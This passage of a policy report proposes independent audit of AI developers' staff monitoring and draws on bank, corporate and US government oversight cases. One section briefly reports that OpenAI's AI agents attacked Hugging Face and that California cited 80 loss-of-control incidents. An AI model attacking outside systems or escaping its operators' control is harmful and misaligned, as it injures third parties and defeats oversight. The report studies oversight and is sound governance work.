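METR's broader access at Anthropic excludes customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information. The last exclusion could matter in a case against an executive, because companies often run sensitive staff inquiries through their lawyers, which may make the files privileged. An executive might be able to keep a leak inquiry from an outside evaluator just by having a lawyer direct it.

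The company has a sound reason for the exclusion, since showing privileged advice to an outsider can make it available to opponents in court. But the company could list each inquiry's date, the rank of the people involved and the name of the person who requested it without including any legal advice. Such a list could show an evaluator, for example, that two executives had requested most of the searches of staff messages.

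#### Who decides what the public reads

Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report that NDTV cites. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also has sections on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

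Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold from the public version of the report. The report would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement with the company. This would work well for findings about executives. A chief executive could argue that the details of an alert exemption were secret, but the reviewer would decide, and readers would know that the executive had objected.

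#### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. OpenAI therefore controlled who came in and for how long.

The investigators examined records concerning the agents, which METR reported had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people, each reading one item a minute for eight hours a day, would need about 49 days to read them all. The investigators warned that the AI agents they relied on heavily for the analysis had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

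Auditors who reviewed a company's access logs would face the same problem on a larger scale. If they used the company's models to search the logs, they would also depend on a tool that its executives might be able to alter. They could test for tampering by planting a few known exemptions in a copy of the records and seeing whether the models found them.

### Terms for an audit of staff monitoring

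A developer that wanted an outside audit to cover its executives could write this into the contract without waiting for a new law. The auditor would review exemptions from alerts, inquiries into senior people, and executive-requested searches of employees' messages. The auditor would get the original record of changes to the logging settings and the outside custodian's summaries, so that the security team could not choose what to show. Security staff could speak to the auditor privately, without telling the company.

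As with internal audit, the audit committee would choose the auditor, and its chair would be the first to see drafts about the chief executive. If anyone refused the auditor access, the auditor could publish that fact after a fixed period, such as 90 days.

The contract could also require the chief executive to sign a statement each year that no account was exempt from logging except those on an attached list. This would cost almost nothing. A knowingly false statement would be evidence against him, and if the company repeated the claim in its published framework, it could face a penalty under SB 53. An engineer who knew of an exemption could also check it against the list.

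Embedded auditors with company laptops can steal secrets as easily as employees can, so the insider-threat programme should monitor them too. But an executive could then use a security alert to remove an auditor who was investigating him. The head of security should be able to suspend an auditor's access in an emergency, provided that the audit committee hears about the suspension at once and decides within a few days whether to continue it.

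A contract also gives an auditor much weaker powers than a court order gives a prosecutor. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. Under its agreements with evaluators, OpenAI withholds some records from them, but in a lawsuit a judge can order the company to produce relevant documents unless a protection such as legal privilege applies.

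## Companies and banks: rules and failures

For decades, bank regulators have been able to read internal auditors' files, question staff and fine chief executives. Regulators, prosecutors and courts have documented several cases in which company leaders turned investigators on critics or colleagues, and others in which auditors caught or missed serious wrongdoing. These cases cannot show how common capture is, because an unknown number of others never came out. Clumsy attempts are probably overrepresented among the known cases, since skilful ones are harder to discover.

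### Leaders who turned investigators on people

#### Barclays

In June 2016, a member of Barclays' board received an anonymous letter from someone claiming to be a shareholder. It criticised the hiring of a senior employee and the way the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with concerns about that person at a previous employer. Three days later, a Barclays office in New York received a similar letter, supposedly from staff.

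Staley thought the accusations were malicious and would make it harder to recruit senior people. On 28 June he asked Group Security, which investigates threats to the bank, to find out who had written the shareholder's letter, according to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks. The next day, senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal, advised him to leave the author alone. He agreed, and the whistleblowing team told Group Security to stop.

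On 8 July, the compliance department told Staley that the allegations appeared unsubstantiated and that it would not try to identify the authors. The PRA found that he mistakenly took this to mean the shareholder's letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Three days later he told Group Security that he had clearance to continue. He did not tell compliance, the lawyers or the rest of the board. Through contacts in the United States, Group Security learned when and where the author had bought the postage and what it cost. It tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase, and gave up in early August.

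Barclays' Group Security could have refused the order to trace the anonymous author. Less than two weeks earlier, the whistleblowing team had told it that such tracing was unacceptable, and a call to compliance would have shown that there was no clearance. But the person claiming to have clearance was the chief executive, Jes Staley. In its *Written Notice* (2018) to the bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) concluded that Staley had been able to give the order despite Barclays' whistleblowing policies.

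The board found out in early 2017, investigated and told the regulators. The PRA fined Staley £321,230, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined him £321,200, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018). Together the fines came to about 14% of his annual pay. The bank also cut his bonus, as American Banker reported, but he kept his job. New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $15 million. The regulator found that the bank had given out false information during the search, according to WealthBriefing.

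The PRA also required Barclays to submit annual reports covering the next three years. Each had to list every whistleblowing case against a senior manager or director, every attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower and every complaint of retaliation, with the records attached. A senior person had to certify that the report was complete. An AI developer could send the same kind of certified report to its audit committee and outside auditor. An executive who wanted to hide an attempt to identify a whistleblower would then need someone to sign a false statement.

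Staley had reasoned that a shareholder's letter fell outside a policy on employees. The FCA notes that Barclays' policy did cover only employees at the time, and that since September 2016 British rules have protected concerns raised by anyone. An AI developer's policy should also protect concerns raised by anyone, because they might come from a contractor or an evaluator at another organisation.

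#### Hewlett-Packard

At the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP), the board's non-executive chair, Patricia Dunn, had investigators look in 2005 and 2006 for the person leaking confidential board discussions to journalists. Kevin Hunsaker, a company lawyer who was also HP's director of ethics, led the later part of the inquiry. HP hired a detective firm, whose subcontractors obtained the call records of directors, journalists and others by calling phone companies and pretending to be the people whose records they wanted.

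Vincent Nye, an investigator in HP's security unit, warned his superiors in February 2006 that this was probably illegal and urged them to stop, but they carried on. Dunn later said she had relied on assurances that the methods were legal.

The investigators identified a director, George Keyworth, as a source. When Dunn told the board in May 2006, another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest. HP announced his departure without giving the reason, but Perkins kept pressing the company, and in September it disclosed what the investigators had done. Dunn resigned that month. California charged her, Hunsaker and three outside investigators with crimes. A judge dismissed the charges against Dunn in 2007, so no court decided whether she had broken the law.

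HP paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case with California. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that HP should have disclosed why Perkins had left, but did not fine it. Congress also made it a federal crime to obtain phone records under false pretences.

Moving leak inquiries from the chief executive to the board would not have prevented this, because Dunn was already independent of management. Her conflict of interest was with her fellow directors, whom she was investigating. If HP had needed approval from an outside lawyer with no part in the boardroom dispute, that lawyer could have asked how the investigators planned to get the records. Nye could also have taken his warning to that lawyer.

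#### Credit Suisse

The Swiss financial regulator FINMA found that between 2016 and 2019, the bank Credit Suisse planned seven operations to have people followed, and carried out most of them (*Credit Suisse observation activities*, 2021). The targets included two members of the bank's executive board, as well as former employees and third parties abroad.

The best-known target was Iqbal Khan, the former head of wealth management, who was moving to the rival bank UBS. In September 2019 he noticed he was being followed in Zurich, and the press soon reported it. A law firm hired by Credit Suisse concluded that the chief operating officer, Pierre-Olivier Bouée, had ordered the surveillance through the head of security. It found no evidence that the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, had known. Bouée and the head of security left the bank, and Thiam resigned a few months later.

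Credit Suisse had no rule against following people or on who could approve it, so a security officer who wanted to refuse such an order would have had little basis for doing so. FINMA found that managers mostly decided informally, without giving clear reasons. Some of those involved used outside messaging apps, against the bank's policy, or paid for the work through intermediaries. Someone altered an invoice to hide what one operation had cost.

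For a long time, the bank's own inquiry did not uncover the full scale of the surveillance, and some of what the bank told FINMA was incomplete or wrong. FINMA (2019) appointed an independent auditor to investigate. A company that investigates itself after a leak may examine only the case the press has already reported.

FINMA reprimanded two people and opened proceedings against three more. Swiss law does not allow it to fine banks, but it ordered the bank to have both its chief executive and its chair approve any future surveillance, and to keep records of the decision. Under a similar rule, Staley would have needed approval from Barclays' chair, and Dunn from HP's chief executive. The rule would give less protection to a critic who had embarrassed both the chief executive and the chair, so an AI developer should add a third approver from outside the company.

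### Auditors who found a fraud and auditors who missed one

#### WorldCom

From 2001, Scott Sullivan, the finance chief of the American telecoms company WorldCom, had staff record ordinary running costs, mostly fees for using other companies' networks, as long-term investments. This spread the costs over many years and made WorldCom look much more profitable than it was. Two accountants who made the false entries considered resigning, but Sullivan persuaded them to stay.

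Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported to Sullivan day to day but could also go to the board's audit committee. In the spring of 2002, her team began examining the company's capital spending. One of her auditors, Gene Morse, had obtained wide access to the accounting system, so he could trace entries without asking the finance department. The auditors did some of the work at night and copied what they found in case someone destroyed the evidence.

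In June, Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit. Cooper took her concerns to the chair of the audit committee, Max Bobbitt. About two weeks later, the board dismissed Sullivan, and the company announced that it had found $3.8 billion in false entries. Later investigations more than doubled that figure. Sullivan pleaded guilty and received five years in prison. A jury convicted the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who was sentenced to 25 years. One of the two accountants, Betty Vinson, also went to prison.

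Cooper's line to the committee let her get around Sullivan, the finance chief. Morse's access mattered at least as much, because the committee needed evidence and Sullivan controlled the people who would normally supply it. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be an auditor who can read the access logs and alert settings directly. Even so, WorldCom's internal auditors had left most financial auditing to an outside firm, Arthur Andersen, and the fraud went on for more than a year before the internal auditors found it.

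#### Wells Fargo

David Julian, chief auditor of the American bank Wells Fargo, had a much better reporting line than Cooper. He reported to the chair of the board's audit committee and regularly presented to directors. Meanwhile, thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales targets were opening millions of accounts without customers' permission.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, set out its case in its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). From 2014 to 2016, the bank's risk committee ranked sales conduct among its five highest risks in every quarter but one. Yet in those three years, no audit tested how staff opened accounts in the bank's roughly 6,000 branches.

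An audit planned for 2015 should have done so, but that October the audit department removed sales practices from its scope. Julian had told the audit committee in July that the audit would cover them, and he repeated this after the removal, in November and the following February. He testified that he did not learn of the removal until March 2016.

The OCC found that Julian had been reckless in failing to plan adequate audits, failing to alert the board to the problem and leaving known failures out of his recommendations on pay. It fined Julian $7 million and his deputy, Paul McLinko, $1.5 million. It said McLinko had also failed to stay independent of the business he audited. Both men argued that the OCC should have judged them only by the IIA's standards. The OCC answered that those are a baseline and auditors at large banks must also meet its own, more specific standards.

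Both men appealed the penalties to a federal court, and in April 2025 the OCC settled with them for $100,000 and $50,000 instead. Neither admitted wrongdoing (Inman, 2025), and no federal court ruled on the findings.

In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian says he believes the OCC blamed him to distract from its own poor supervision. He pointed to a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner wrote that management was the problem and that the agency was giving managers a "free ride" by focusing on audit. The OCC maintains that its case was fully supported. It cites a September 2016 email in which Julian wrote that he did not think his department had tested for this kind of activity.

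The gap in the audits therefore seems well established, but how far Julian was personally to blame remains disputed. The OCC's decision against him rests on failures to act, not on an executive's order to ignore problems, so this may not have been capture. An auditor whom executives cannot easily dismiss can still fail to examine the company's most serious risks. Directors could guard against this by asking which audit tested each top risk and reading what that audit covered. At an AI developer, they might find that nobody had checked who can exempt an account from monitoring.

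In a third Wells Fargo case, the OCC alleged that Claudia Russ Anderson, a senior risk officer, had successfully pushed to leave information about dismissals out of a memo for a board committee. She denied the allegations. In January 2025 the OCC imposed a $10 million penalty on her and banned her from banking. It dropped both that October, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. The settlement replaced the earlier orders, as Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025) explains.

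### Who may dismiss a bank's auditor

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, sets international standards that its members are expected to put into national rules. In 2012 it published 20 principles on internal audit in banks. One principle places every activity and every part of a bank within the auditors' scope, so a chief executive who wanted to keep the executive offices out of the audit plan would have to argue against it.

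Under the Committee's 2015 principles on corporate governance, the board or its audit committee should select the head of internal audit and decide on any dismissal. The bank should disclose a dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive who persuaded a friendly board to remove the auditor could therefore still face questions from a supervisor whom neither the executive nor the board could dismiss. Audit reports should also reach the board without management filtering them.

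Under the OCC's 2014 "heightened standards" for large US banks, the audit committee approves the appointment, removal and pay of the chief audit executive, who ranks one level below the chief executive. No executive who runs a business line may oversee the auditors, but the chief executive may handle administrative matters. These standards are stricter on pay than the IIA's, which only ask for the board's views.

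The OCC's heightened standards may soon apply to far fewer banks. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, while keeping the option of including smaller banks that are highly complex or risky. This would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). Mondaq expects a fall from 31 to 5, but it counts organisations, and the figures probably differ because one organisation can own several banks. The OCC took comments on the proposal until March 2026. Banks outside the standards would still face more general rules on internal audit.

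Supervisors also deal with auditors directly. The Basel principles call for supervisors and internal auditors to meet regularly, compare findings and check whether the bank has fixed known weaknesses. The OCC permanently assigns examiners to the largest banks, where they can read audit files and question staff. In Britain, regulators must approve the person a large bank chooses to head internal audit. An auditor whose findings are repeatedly left out of reports to the board can therefore tell someone outside the bank, and a supervisor can find the omissions by comparing the auditor's working papers with those reports.

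### What AI developers could copy

AI developers lack four things that support the separation of audit from command in banks.

| Feature | At a large bank | At a frontier developer | Who could introduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence that can be withdrawn | The bank cannot operate without one | No general licence to train or sell models in the United States | Only a state |
| A resident supervisor | Officials with legal powers to see records | Evaluators whose access depends on a contract | A developer can invite evaluators; only a state can compel access |
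| Settled audit standards | The IIA's standards and stricter ones from regulators | The IIA's standards, if the company chooses to follow them | A developer can adopt them; a state can make them binding |
| Personal liability | Fines and bans for individuals, including auditors | Mostly penalties for companies, though fraud laws apply to individuals | A developer can reclaim pay; fines and bans need a state |

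#### A licence

A regulator rarely withdraws a large bank's licence, since that could cause a financial panic, but the threat still makes banks take milder orders more seriously. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until the bank improved its governance and risk management, and did not lift the limit until June 2025. A state could, for example, similarly cap the computing power an AI developer uses for new training runs until the company fixes its controls on staff and executives.

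The European Commission already has a related power to require a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. That power would be hard to use against a captured security team, since the AI Act's duties are about models. A developer cannot make up for this alone. It could promise to stop training if its monitors lost their independence, but the chief executive might decide whether they had.

#### A resident supervisor

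The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI resemble resident bank examiners, but their contracts mainly concern models, and the companies can decline to renew those contracts. A developer could move closer to the banking arrangement by letting outside auditors read internal audit's working papers and by telling them whenever the head of internal audit leaves.

Resident supervisors can also grow too close to the people they supervise. Russ Anderson told American Banker that Wells Fargo had asked her to improve its relationship with the OCC, and that she succeeded. In 2017 the OCC admitted that it had identified serious problems with the bank's sales practices but had not acted effectively in time. A government watchdog later found that the OCC's top examiner at Wells Fargo had improperly tipped off the bank about an investigation. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by rotating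 its staff every few years and having a second team check a sample of their work.

Even a determined supervisor may fail to reform a bank. FINMA (2023) says it took far-reaching measures to correct Credit Suisse's governance and risk culture long before the crisis in which the bank nearly became insolvent. Those measures may have been too weak, and FINMA has an interest in defending its record.

#### Audit standards

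Without any new research on AI, a developer could now adopt the IIA's standards and the banks' rules on pay, dismissal and disclosure. Its audit committee could also promise to disclose the departure of any chief audit executive and publish that person's own account of the reasons.

The Wells Fargo case suggests why a state might still want to write its own standards. If a developer's chief auditor never examined exemptions for executives, he could argue that no professional standard specifically required him to. A regulator could remove that excuse by requiring auditors to test those exemptions every year.

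#### Personal liability

The fraud laws that sent WorldCom's executives to prison also apply to people at AI developers who deceive investors. They are less useful when an executive orders a search for an anonymous critic without telling investors anything false. Staley was fined under rules on how senior bankers must behave. In 2025 a tribunal also upheld a ban on his holding senior posts in finance, in a separate matter over a letter he had approved, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025). AI executives do not hold a comparable licence.

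American regulators seem to have kept their power to punish individual bankers without a jury. That looked doubtful when the OCC settled with Julian, and the judge who had heard his case speculated that the agency settled because it expected to lose on appeal. But one appeals court rejected a challenge to OCC penalties in September 2025, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. Another upheld a similar process at the FDIC, also a bank regulator, in August 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Seventh Circuit upholds FDIC’s in-house enforcement process* (2026). A future AI regulator could ask for the same power, though courts might treat a new industry differently.

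A developer could create some personal liability by contract. Executives would agree to forfeit bonuses and unvested shares if they ordered a search for an anonymous complainant without approval, or had a log switched off. The audit committee would decide each case after hearing from the executive. The amounts would have to be large. A fine of 14% of annual pay would mean little to a founder who owned shares worth billions of dollars, and many founders' shares have already vested.

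Insurance can weaken the deterrent further. Wells Fargo's policy paid the legal bills of Julian, McLinko and Russ Anderson, which American Banker estimates at tens of millions of dollars or more. Julian said that without it he would have had to settle years earlier, whether or not he was at fault. A developer could therefore insure people's defence costs but bar the policy from covering any pay they forfeit. It should also set heavier penalties for ordering a cover-up than for failing to detect one, or capable auditors may turn down the job.

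## Governments: watchdogs and the officials they watch

US inspectors general work inside the departments they examine, much like a company's internal auditors, whereas bank supervisors work for a separate agency. Inspectors general audit spending, investigate misconduct and take complaints from whistleblowers. Congress set up the system in the Inspector General Act of 1978 and has amended it several times to protect the inspectors general.

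### Reports that the department head cannot edit

The president nominates and the Senate confirms the inspector general of each large department. Under the Act, the choice should be based on integrity and ability, without regard to political affiliation. The department's head has general supervision over the inspector general but normally cannot stop an audit or investigation. In a few departments, including Defense and Justice, the head can block one on grounds such as national security, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

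Inspectors general have a legal right to their department's records and can subpoena documents from outside companies. Most cannot force a former official to testify, so someone under investigation can sometimes avoid questions by resigning.

Twice a year, the inspector general sends a report to the department's head, who has 30 days to pass it to Congress. The head may attach comments but may not change the text. For especially serious problems, the limit is seven days. An AI developer could easily copy this rule. The chief executive could attach a reply to an audit report, but the audit committee would receive the auditor's unaltered text within a week.

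### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed a group of inspectors general. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) puts the number at 17. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their departments then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

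The law required the president to notify Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general. After Trump dismissed inspectors general in his first term and cited only a loss of confidence, Congress strengthened the rule in 2022. Law & Crime reports that the notice must now include a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". When Trump removed inspectors general in January 2025, he gave Congress neither the notice nor the reasons.

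Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. The Justice Department replied that the president could remove them at any time, because the law puts the duty to notify Congress in a separate sentence from the power of removal, TribLive reported. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate the inspectors general. If she reinstated them, he could send Congress a proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. She wrote that losing 30 days in office was not an irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

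Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided another case about the president's power to dismiss officials. The Court ruled in June 2026. In July, eighteen months after the dismissals, the eight had still won no remedy, and Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

Meanwhile, Trump had begun to fill the posts. The Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason as inspector general for Veterans Affairs, although she had been a senior adviser to the secretary she would now oversee. Trump also replaced the Education Department's acting inspector general, René Rocque, who had told Congress that officials there were stonewalling an investigation. The timing does not prove that he did so in response, and the law allows him to replace acting heads with other staff from inspectors general's offices.

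An analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit group, found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024 (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). Wider cuts to the federal workforce probably explain part of this.

### Giving reasons and needing a good one

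The law required Trump to give reasons for dismissing an inspector general, but nobody else had to find those reasons good enough. Other officials have had stronger protection, with mixed results:

| Official | Limit on dismissal | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Notice to Congress 30 days ahead, with reasons | The president broke the law, but they do not get their jobs back |
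| Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor | Only for a cause that serves the efficiency of the service, after notice and a chance to reply | Her dismissal was unlawful, and she gets retroactive reinstatement and back pay |
| Members of the Federal Trade Commission | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | The limit itself is unconstitutional |

The Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey by email in July 2025 without giving a reason. Furman (2026) held in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that the dismissal was unlawful. His ruling came 15 months after the email, and her back pay stops in December because she had taken another job, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. Even where the law bars dismissing a watchdog, a ruling may therefore compensate the watchdog without restoring the lost oversight.

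The Supreme Court decided the Federal Trade Commission case, which Reyes had been waiting for, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must have "officers he can trust", as quoted in PJ Media's *Federal Court Defies Supreme Court, Rules Trump Can't Fire DEI Officers* (2026). Courts are still working out how far the ruling reaches. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that an appeals court heard arguments in November about members of two little-known boards.

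A developer faces the same choice when it writes a contract for its chief audit executive. If the contract requires only notice and reasons, the chief executive could write that the company needs someone with more technical experience, and the auditor would be gone a month later. If the contract bars dismissal without good cause, the auditor could ask an arbitrator to decide whether the stated reason was true and serious enough to justify dismissal.

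A notice period still has some value, because a month is long enough to finish a draft report, hand over the evidence and talk to directors. The inspectors general lost that month when their departments locked them out. A developer could prevent this by making any dismissal without notice invalid under the contract, and by keeping the auditor's account open until the audit committee agrees to close it.

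Strong protection would also make it hard to remove an auditor who was incompetent or who used the company's records to pursue a personal enemy. The audit committee should therefore be able to suspend an auditor quickly, but dismissal should take longer.

### Federal insider-threat programmes

The US government has had common rules on insider threats since President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. The order requires every agency that uses classified computer networks to run a programme to detect such threats. Minimum standards followed in November 2012. Both texts appear in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011).

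Under the standards, the head of the agency keeps command of the programme and appoints a senior official to run it. That official writes a policy for the agency head to approve and sends the agency head a proposed budget and an annual report. The agency head also chooses the officials who check whether the programme follows the law. If an AI developer copied this arrangement, the chief executive would appoint both the head of the programme and the people who review it.

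Some oversight comes from outside the agency. A task force led jointly by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence assesses the programmes and reports to a committee of senior officials from several departments. The order does not authorise the task force to examine an agency's systems without first consulting the agency's head, which gives the head time to prepare. All of these officials ultimately work for the president. The 2012 policy's definition of an employee excludes the president and vice-president, so the programme does not cover them.

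#### Protection for whistleblowers

Under the order, programmes may not try to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Each programme must consult the agency's lawyers and civil liberties officials. Staff must learn how the rules protect them from unnecessary monitoring, including monitoring done in retaliation. A separate presidential directive, also from 2012, bans retaliation against intelligence staff who make protected disclosures and lets them appeal to an inspector general.

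These protections have three weaknesses. A programme that monitors everything on a network will collect protected messages. The order gives employees no right they can enforce in court, so whistleblowers have to rely on other laws. The standards call for procedures for a programme to request sensitive records, including those of inspectors general, which may contain complainants' names. An AI developer's rules should bar its monitoring programme from making such requests to the audit committee or whistleblower channel.

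Cleared employees must also sign an agreement that the agency may monitor them on any of its networks, classified or not. This tells them about the monitoring, but it may also discourage them from using a work computer to contact an inspector general.

#### Changes since 2012

The task force considered new standards in 2017 and 2018 but decided against them because it thought one set of stricter rules would not fit every agency. Instead, it published a "maturity framework" from which agencies can choose improvements that suit them. The 2012 standards therefore remain the minimum.

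The 2011 order and the 2012 standards also affect some private companies. DCSA's *ISL 2026-01* (2026), guidance from the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' security, confirms that companies cleared for classified work must have an insider-threat programme, and traces that duty to the order and the standards. An AI developer with such a clearance would have to run a programme for its classified work, which would strengthen its monitoring of staff but would not make the monitors independent of its executives.

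Part of Obama's order relies on a 1990 directive about the security of government computer systems, which Trump replaced in June 2026. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the new policy puts the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of protecting those systems nationally. The policy does not appear to change who runs insider-threat programmes or the protections for whistleblowers.

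### The NSA's two-person rule

The 2011 order did not stop Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the NSA, from copying classified documents, which newspapers began publishing in June 2013. System administrators keep an organisation's computers running and often need access to files unrelated to their own work. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, then told Congress that the agency was introducing a two-person rule for its roughly 1,000 system administrators, so that none of them could reach or move the most sensitive data alone. In August he said he planned to replace about 90% of them with automated systems.

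A 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had only partly carried out these reforms. The agency had not consistently secured its server racks and machine rooms, and had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges. The NSA's director could not dismiss the inspector general, whose findings are more reliable than the agency's own announcement.

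How administrators are paired also matters. Suppose an organisation has 100 administrators, two of whom are dishonest. If a computer assigns partners at random, a dishonest administrator has a 1 in 99 chance of working with the other one. If administrators choose their own partners, the two can choose each other. Random pairing takes almost no extra effort.

The NSA designed its two-person rule to stop another administrator like Edward Snowden from leaking secrets, not to stop a director who commanded both administrators. As with changes to a log, stopping an executive would require at least one approver whom the executive could not dismiss.

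### The FDA's surveillance of its scientists

Starting in 2008, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained to Congress that managers were pressing them to approve medical imaging devices they considered unsafe or ineffective. Confidential details about one company's device later appeared in the press. In April 2010, managers in the scientists' own division had monitoring software installed on one scientist's computer, then on four more.

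The FDA had a legitimate reason to look for a leak, because the law protects companies' trade secrets. But the software took frequent screenshots and recorded keystrokes, so it captured much more than leaked secrets, including the scientists' messages to congressional staff, their lawyers and the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects whistleblowers.

In May 2010, the inspector general of the FDA's parent department declined the FDA's request for a criminal investigation. The office saw no evidence of a crime and noted that the law can protect disclosures about public safety to Congress and the press. The monitoring continued, and its scale became public in July 2012 after a contractor accidentally posted about 80,000 pages of the collected material on a public website.

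In a February 2014 report, the inspector general found that the FDA had reasonable concerns about leaks, but that its officials had not first checked whether such broad monitoring was lawful. A harsher report by congressional staff, released the same month, criticised the FDA for capturing protected communications and for starting the monitoring without written authorisation or proper legal advice.

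Several of the scientists lost their jobs or did not have their contracts renewed, although the FDA denied retaliating. No senior official appears to have lost a job over the monitoring. In June 2012 the Office of Special Counsel warned all federal agencies not to target protected communications, and the FDA later began to require written approval and a legal review before it monitored an employee.

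The request for monitoring came from the division whose managers the scientists had accused. An AI developer could block such a request at the start by barring managers from requesting or directing inquiries into anyone who has complained about them. A requirement to state the grounds in writing would also have narrowed the search, because looking for one company's trade secrets did not require a copy of every letter to Congress.

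### The CIA's search of Senate files

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating how the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read the documents in a building the agency had leased, on computers it had supplied. It set aside part of the network for the staff's own work and agreed not to access that part.

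By January 2014, the CIA suspected that Senate staff had obtained an internal review the agency had not meant to give them. CIA employees searched the staff's part of the network to find out how. The CIA's acting general counsel then reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said in a speech that the lawyer's own name appeared more than 1,600 times in the committee's study. CIA Director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked into Senate computers.

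The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, found in July 2014 that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly accessed the staff's files or caused others to do so. The security office had also reviewed some of the staff's emails. Buckley found that the report to the Justice Department had no factual basis, because its author had received inaccurate information, and said that the three computer specialists had lacked candour in interviews.

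Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department opened no criminal investigation of either side. Brennan also set up an accountability board, led by the former senator Evan Bayh. In January 2015 the board recommended no discipline for the five employees, finding that they had acted reasonably under unclear rules. The board included outsiders, but the head of the agency under review had appointed its members.

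Feinstein could still describe the search on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects members from being sued over what they say, and the committee published a summary of its study that December. But even a Senate committee had left its working files on a computer network run by the people it was investigating. Directors or outside auditors at an AI developer could make the same mistake by using company laptops. They can read company records on company machines, but should keep their notes, drafts and messages elsewhere.

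### Caputo's proposal for AI developers

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes giving AI developers' safety teams some of the protection that independent agencies have had from presidents. Its main models are the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank pays its costs from the interest on its own securities. A president who wanted lower interest rates before an election would therefore have little direct leverage over the bank.

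Caputo applies this to two groups at OpenAI. In 2024, the Preparedness Team studied dangerous capabilities in models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the advisory group's members after consulting the board. They rotated every year and had no stated protection from dismissal. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees to tell it when to overrule him.

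He mainly suggests that the board should have to ratify appointments, that members should be protected from removal, and that the company should give the groups reserved funding that does not depend on its growth. The groups would also report directly to the board.

Caputo acknowledges that protected teams could slow decisions and use up resources, and that courts were already becoming hostile to independent agencies when he wrote. He also thinks that government regulation would still be necessary, and that even strong internal institutions might fail, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

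The courts have since rejected part of his model. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Federal Trade Commissioners' protection from dismissal without cause, while a separate case left a narrow exception for officials such as Federal Reserve governors (Blaze News, *No slaughter for the CIA's DEI office — yet*, 2026). The ruling matters less for companies because it rests on the president's constitutional powers, which chief executives don't have. A developer can still promise in a contract not to dismiss an auditor without cause.

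Roberts's argument about trust is harder to dismiss, since a chief executive also needs colleagues who will carry out decisions. Caputo answers that the comparison favours more independence in companies. A president is supposed to serve the public, so their aims should overlap with an agency's. But an AI developer also has to make a profit, which can conflict with its safety promises.

### What Congress has and a board may lack

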